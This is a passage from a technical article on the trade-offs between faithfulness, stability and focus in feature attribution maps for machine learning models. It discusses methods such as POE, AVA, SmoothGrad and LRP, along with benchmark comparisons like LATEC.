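Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 makes the maps much more stable, but they become less faithful and lose most of their focus. The highest possible entropy for two features is 0.69.

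We could keep the maps focused by marking the same feature at both inputs. If both maps are $(0.5, 0)$, the difference between them is zero, and so is the entropy of each. But the error is 1.5, compared with 1 if both maps are $(0.5, 0.5)$, and the map at the second input marks only a feature that has no effect there.

### When there is no conflict

For a sparse linear model, one map can be focused, stable and faithful. If the output is $2x_1 + x_2$ and the other 98 pixels have no effect, the gradient is $(2, 1, 0, \dots, 0)$ at every input. This map is exactly faithful and never changes. Its entropy is 0.64, while the maximum for 100 pixels is 4.61.

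Linearity alone isn't enough, because the constant gradient can still have no focus, as in the model that averages 100 pixels.

### Optimising the properties directly

Most attribution methods compute a map by a fixed formula, and researchers check its properties afterwards. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, start from the properties instead. Their method, Property Optimized Explanations (POE), looks for the maps that minimise a weighted sum of losses:

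| Property | Loss |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | $\sum_n \lVert M(x_n) - \nabla f(x_n) \rVert_2^2$ |
| Robustness (stability) | $\sum_{n,m} S_{nm} \lVert M(x_n) - M(x_m) \rVert_2^2$ |
| Spatial smoothness | $\sum_n \sum_{i,j} \tilde{S}_{ij} \left( M_i(x_n) - M_j(x_n) \right)^2$ |
| Complexity | $\sum_n \lVert M(x_n) \rVert_1$ |

Here $S_{nm}$ is the similarity of two inputs and $\tilde{S}_{ij}$ the similarity of two features, such as how close two pixels are. (The robustness loss counts each pair twice, so the row with $\lambda = 1$ above corresponds to a weight of one half.)

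If the inputs are known in advance, the first three losses form a quadratic program, which standard software can solve. Adding the complexity loss requires solving a sequence of such programs. If inputs arrive one at a time, POE uses Gaussian process regression to estimate the explanation function from gradients at a set of sample inputs, which it treats as noisy observations of that function. The kernel, which determines how closely the function's values at different points should agree, encodes robustness and spatial smoothness. Tadesse and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the optimal explanation function as the number of sample inputs grows.

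They state that no map can be optimal on all four properties unless the model is linear. Strictly, all four losses reach zero only if the model is constant, because the complexity loss is zero only for a blank map.

The complexity loss is also a poor measure of focus. The absolute scores add up to 1 in every map in the two-input table, so the loss stays the same when the entropy rises. If we add the loss to the example with a weight of 2/3 and keep $\lambda = 1$, the maps become $(1/3, 0)$ and $(0, 1/3)$. The entropy returns to 0 and the squared difference stays at 0.22, but the two maps once again mark entirely different features. The optimisation keeps the squared difference low by shrinking the scores, and the error doubles to 0.89.

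The conflict can also disappear under another definition of faithfulness. One of POE's alternative losses requires only that $M(x) \cdot x$ equal the output. For the max function at $(0.501, 0.499)$ and $(0.499, 0.501)$, the single map $(0.501, 0.501)$ meets this condition exactly at both inputs. This is a weak test, though, because a map that gives the smaller feature a score of about 1.004 and the larger one zero also passes.

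### What the optimisation showed

Tadesse and colleagues compared POE with SmoothGrad, LIME and two methods that start from existing maps. AGG takes a weighted average of the maps, and MOFAE uses a genetic algorithm to generate new ones from them. For most of the mathematical functions they tried, only POE covered the full range of optimal trade-offs between faithfulness and robustness. This is expected, since POE minimises the same losses used to score the methods.

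Their results for SmoothGrad are more informative, because they show that raising the noise level doesn't reliably buy robustness. For a sum of cubes, the gradient for each feature is $3x_i^2$, and SmoothGrad's expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[3(x_i + \varepsilon_i)^2\right] = 3x_i^2 + 3\sigma^2$$

SmoothGrad therefore adds the same amount to every score at every input. The differences between maps stay the same, while each map moves further from the gradient. For a sum of exponentials, it multiplies every score by $e^{\sigma^2/2}$. With $\sigma = 1$, all differences between maps grow by 65%, so both properties get worse. (The earlier limit on how fast a SmoothGrad map can change doesn't apply here, because it requires a bounded gradient.)

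These experiments gave every pair of inputs the same similarity, however far apart they were, which is a much stricter requirement than stability between neighbours. The optimal map for each input then lies between its own gradient and the average gradient of all the inputs. With a high enough weight on robustness, every input gets nearly the same map.

Tadesse and colleagues tested the trade-off on a ResNet with ten ImageNet photographs. The maps from the other methods covered only a small part of the range that POE reached. The researchers acknowledge that POE is slow when it has to solve a large quadratic program.

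### Combining several maps

Besides searching for low-entropy combinations, Bhatt and colleagues proposed a way to make maps more stable. Their method, Aggregate Valuation of Antecedents (AVA), averages the Shapley explanations of an input's nearest neighbours in the data, giving closer neighbours more weight.

Replacing ordinary SHAP with AVA reduced the average change in the map between nearby inputs from 0.16 to 0.07 on income records, from 0.22 to 0.13 on flower records and from 0.47 to 0.31 on hospital patient records. The largest change fell much less, and on the flower data it fell only from 1.20 to 1.18. Entropy fell slightly on the income and flower data but rose from 2.33 to 2.61 on the hospital data, where AVA made the maps more stable but less focused, as in the two-input example.

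Bhatt and colleagues don't report how faithful the AVA maps were. They prove that an AVA map consists of Shapley values, but these describe a combination of the neighbours' predictions. The average excludes the input's own explanation. In the two-input example, with one neighbour each, the inputs would swap maps, and each map would mark the wrong feature.

They also prove that the average of several methods' maps is no further from the ideal map than the individual maps are on average. This guarantee is modest, because the best individual map could still be closer.

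### Noise and sensitivity to the class

A map should also depend on which class it explains. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (Maess, Montavon and colleagues, 2025) examines this by taking one input and combining the maps for all of the network's outputs into a matrix. Each column is the map for one output, divided by its total.

The singular values of this matrix, $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, show how strongly it amplifies signals in different directions. Maess and colleagues call $1/\sigma_1$ stability, because a large $\sigma_1$ allows large positive and negative scores that mostly cancel out, which is typical of noise. They use the length of the list of singular values as a measure of sensitivity to the class, and multiply the two:

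$$\mathrm{SSM} = \frac{1}{\sigma_1} \sqrt{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$$

Their stability measure uses a single input, so it doesn't show whether the map changes when the image does. The table shows the measures for two classes and two pixels.

| Map for class A | Map for class B | $1/\sigma_1$ | Sensitivity | SSM | Attribution entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
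| (2, −1) | (−1, 2) | 0.33 | 3.16 | 1.05 | 0.64 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1 | 0 |

Entropy distinguishes the clean maps in the first row from both the uniform maps and the noisy ones. Maess and colleagues describe it as a fairly holistic measure because it detects noise and also penalises maps that spread their scores too widely to separate the classes. But entropy fails in the last row, where both classes get the same focused map. Their sensitivity measure also fails there, giving the same 1.41 as in the first row. The combined score separates the two cases only because $1/\sigma_1$ falls from 1 to 0.71.

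They tested the measures on 100 images each with VGG-16 and a small digit classifier. They varied the noise level in SmoothGrad and a parameter $\gamma$ in LRP, which gives extra weight to positive contributions. Let $c$ be the highest ratio of negative to positive contributions at any unit in a layer. The layer can then increase the total absolute relevance by a factor of at most

$$1 + \frac{2c}{1 - c + \gamma}$$

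If $c = 0.9$, this factor is 19 without the extra weight and 5.5 with $\gamma = 0.3$. The factors for successive layers multiply, so even a small $\gamma$ can remove a lot of noise from a deep network's maps.

As $\gamma$ rose, the maps became less noisy but also less specific to the class. The combined score was best at $\gamma = 0.04$ on both networks. Pixel-flipping, a deletion test that here covered the top 5% of features, was best at 0.07 on digits and 0.30 on ImageNet. Entropy was lowest at 0.10 on digits and 0.30 on ImageNet. Choosing $\gamma$ by either measure would therefore give more smoothing than choosing it by the combined score. On ImageNet, both measures were best at 0.30, the value Maess and colleagues use to illustrate maps with too little class sensitivity.

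For SmoothGrad, entropy was lowest at the smallest noise level, where the maps were visibly unstable. A few extreme scores made up most of the total, so the noise in the rest of the map had little effect on the entropy.

### Do the rankings agree?

Rankings by faithfulness, stability and focus often disagree. Bhatt and colleagues found this for six methods on the hospital data. DeepLIFT was the most faithful, with a correlation of 0.84 between its scores and the effect of setting ten features to zero, but the least stable. SHAP was the least faithful, at 0.31, and the most stable. Integrated Gradients came second on both faithfulness and stability, so a good compromise was possible. The faithfulness ranking changed with the number of features set to zero, and differences in scale may have affected the stability ranking.

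Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) present a much larger comparison, LATEC, in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. It covers 17 attribution methods, 20 measures and nine datasets of images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds, with three model architectures for each kind of data. No method ranked consistently high on every criterion.

Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines. On images, it had the best average rank for stability and was among the best for faithfulness, but it came last on all three measures of focus. LRP came first on all three measures of focus but did poorly on faithfulness and stability.

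The table gives rank correlations between the criteria, based on the published average ranks of 14 methods on point clouds. A correlation of 1 means that two criteria rank the methods identically. The second column leaves out three methods based on a transformer's attention weights. These methods were very stable but unfocused.

| Criteria | All 14 methods | Without attention methods |
|---|---|---|
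| Faithfulness and stability | −0.69 | −0.56 |
| Faithfulness and focus | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Stability and focus | −0.43 | 0.18 |

With so few methods, correlations between about −0.5 and 0.5 could easily be due to chance. The evidence of a conflict is therefore strongest for faithfulness and stability. The correlation between stability and focus depends on which methods are compared. On images, where all 17 methods are ranked on both, it is −0.33.

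Klein and colleagues distrust their own focus rankings. They measured focus with attribution entropy, the Gini index and a count of scores above a threshold, all of which ignore where the scores fall on the map. Grad-CAM's maps scored as complex on these measures, although Klein and colleagues thought they looked more localised and less noisy than most.

Measures of the same criterion also rank methods differently, which an average rank can hide. One attention method came first of 14 on five stability measures and 12th on the sixth. For four methods, including occlusion and DeepLIFT, measures within a criterion agreed significantly better than random rankings in only about 27% of cases. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) earlier found that most measures rank methods inconsistently and that none is superior in general.

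The problem persists in newer benchmarks. *DocXEval* (2026), which covers models that read documents, reports correlations of only 0.54 to 0.66 between its three measures of complexity. Two of its faithfulness measures had no correlation with the others. Sarpong and Commey recommend using several measures and reporting where they disagree.

### Choosing a balance or requiring faithfulness first

One way to handle these conflicts is to choose the balance for each task. Tadesse and colleagues cite studies in which people audited models better with faithful maps, even complex ones, and answered what-if questions better with robust maps. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* recommends testing methods for each use case, first in a pilot study with many measures on a few images, then in a detailed comparison of the most promising methods.

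But the task doesn't always determine the balance. For detecting bias in a model, Tadesse and colleagues cite one study in favour of spatial smoothness over faithfulness and another in favour of more faithful, less compact maps. The choice can also change which feature ranks as most important. On a cubic function, POE maps with trade-off weights of 0.1 and 0.9 agreed on the top feature only 78% of the time.

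The alternative is to require a minimum level of faithfulness and use focus and stability only to choose between maps that reach it. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) provide some support for this in their study of tabular data, *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. They deliberately damaged explanations and tested which measures detected the damage. The damaged explanations scored better than the intact ones on entropy and the Gini index. Noise can improve these scores by making the attributions less equal. If it turns $(0.5, 0.5)$ into $(0.8, 0.2)$, the entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.50.

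The same study shows why faithfulness is hard to enforce. Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the effects among a feature's values, and infidelity, which is supposed to measure faithfulness, failed to detect the altered explanations. They propose a stricter test, which adds up the effects that an explanation assigns to each feature and checks how closely the total matches the model's predictions on new data. An explanation with shuffled effects should fail this test because it assigns the wrong effect to most values.

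For losses like those in the two-input example, fixing $\lambda$ and limiting the error are closely related, because every limit on the error corresponds to some $\lambda$. Allowing a total squared error of 0.05 gives the same maps as $\lambda = 0.14$, which are $(0.89, 0.11)$ and its reverse. The two approaches differ in practice when the gradients of two neighbours are far apart. The error is largest there if $\lambda$ is fixed, so a loan applicant near a threshold gets one of the least accurate maps, whereas a fixed limit on the error keeps the map accurate but makes it change sharply at the threshold.

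Requiring faithfulness first is the safer rule for anyone who relies on a map to understand the model, but it works only once they have decided what the map should describe. If the map should match the gradient exactly, the input gradient is always the most faithful, and no other map ties with it. If the map should predict the effect of large random changes, SmoothGrad can produce the best one. Some of the apparent preference for robust maps over faithful ones may therefore be a preference for maps that describe something else, such as the model's average behaviour around an input.
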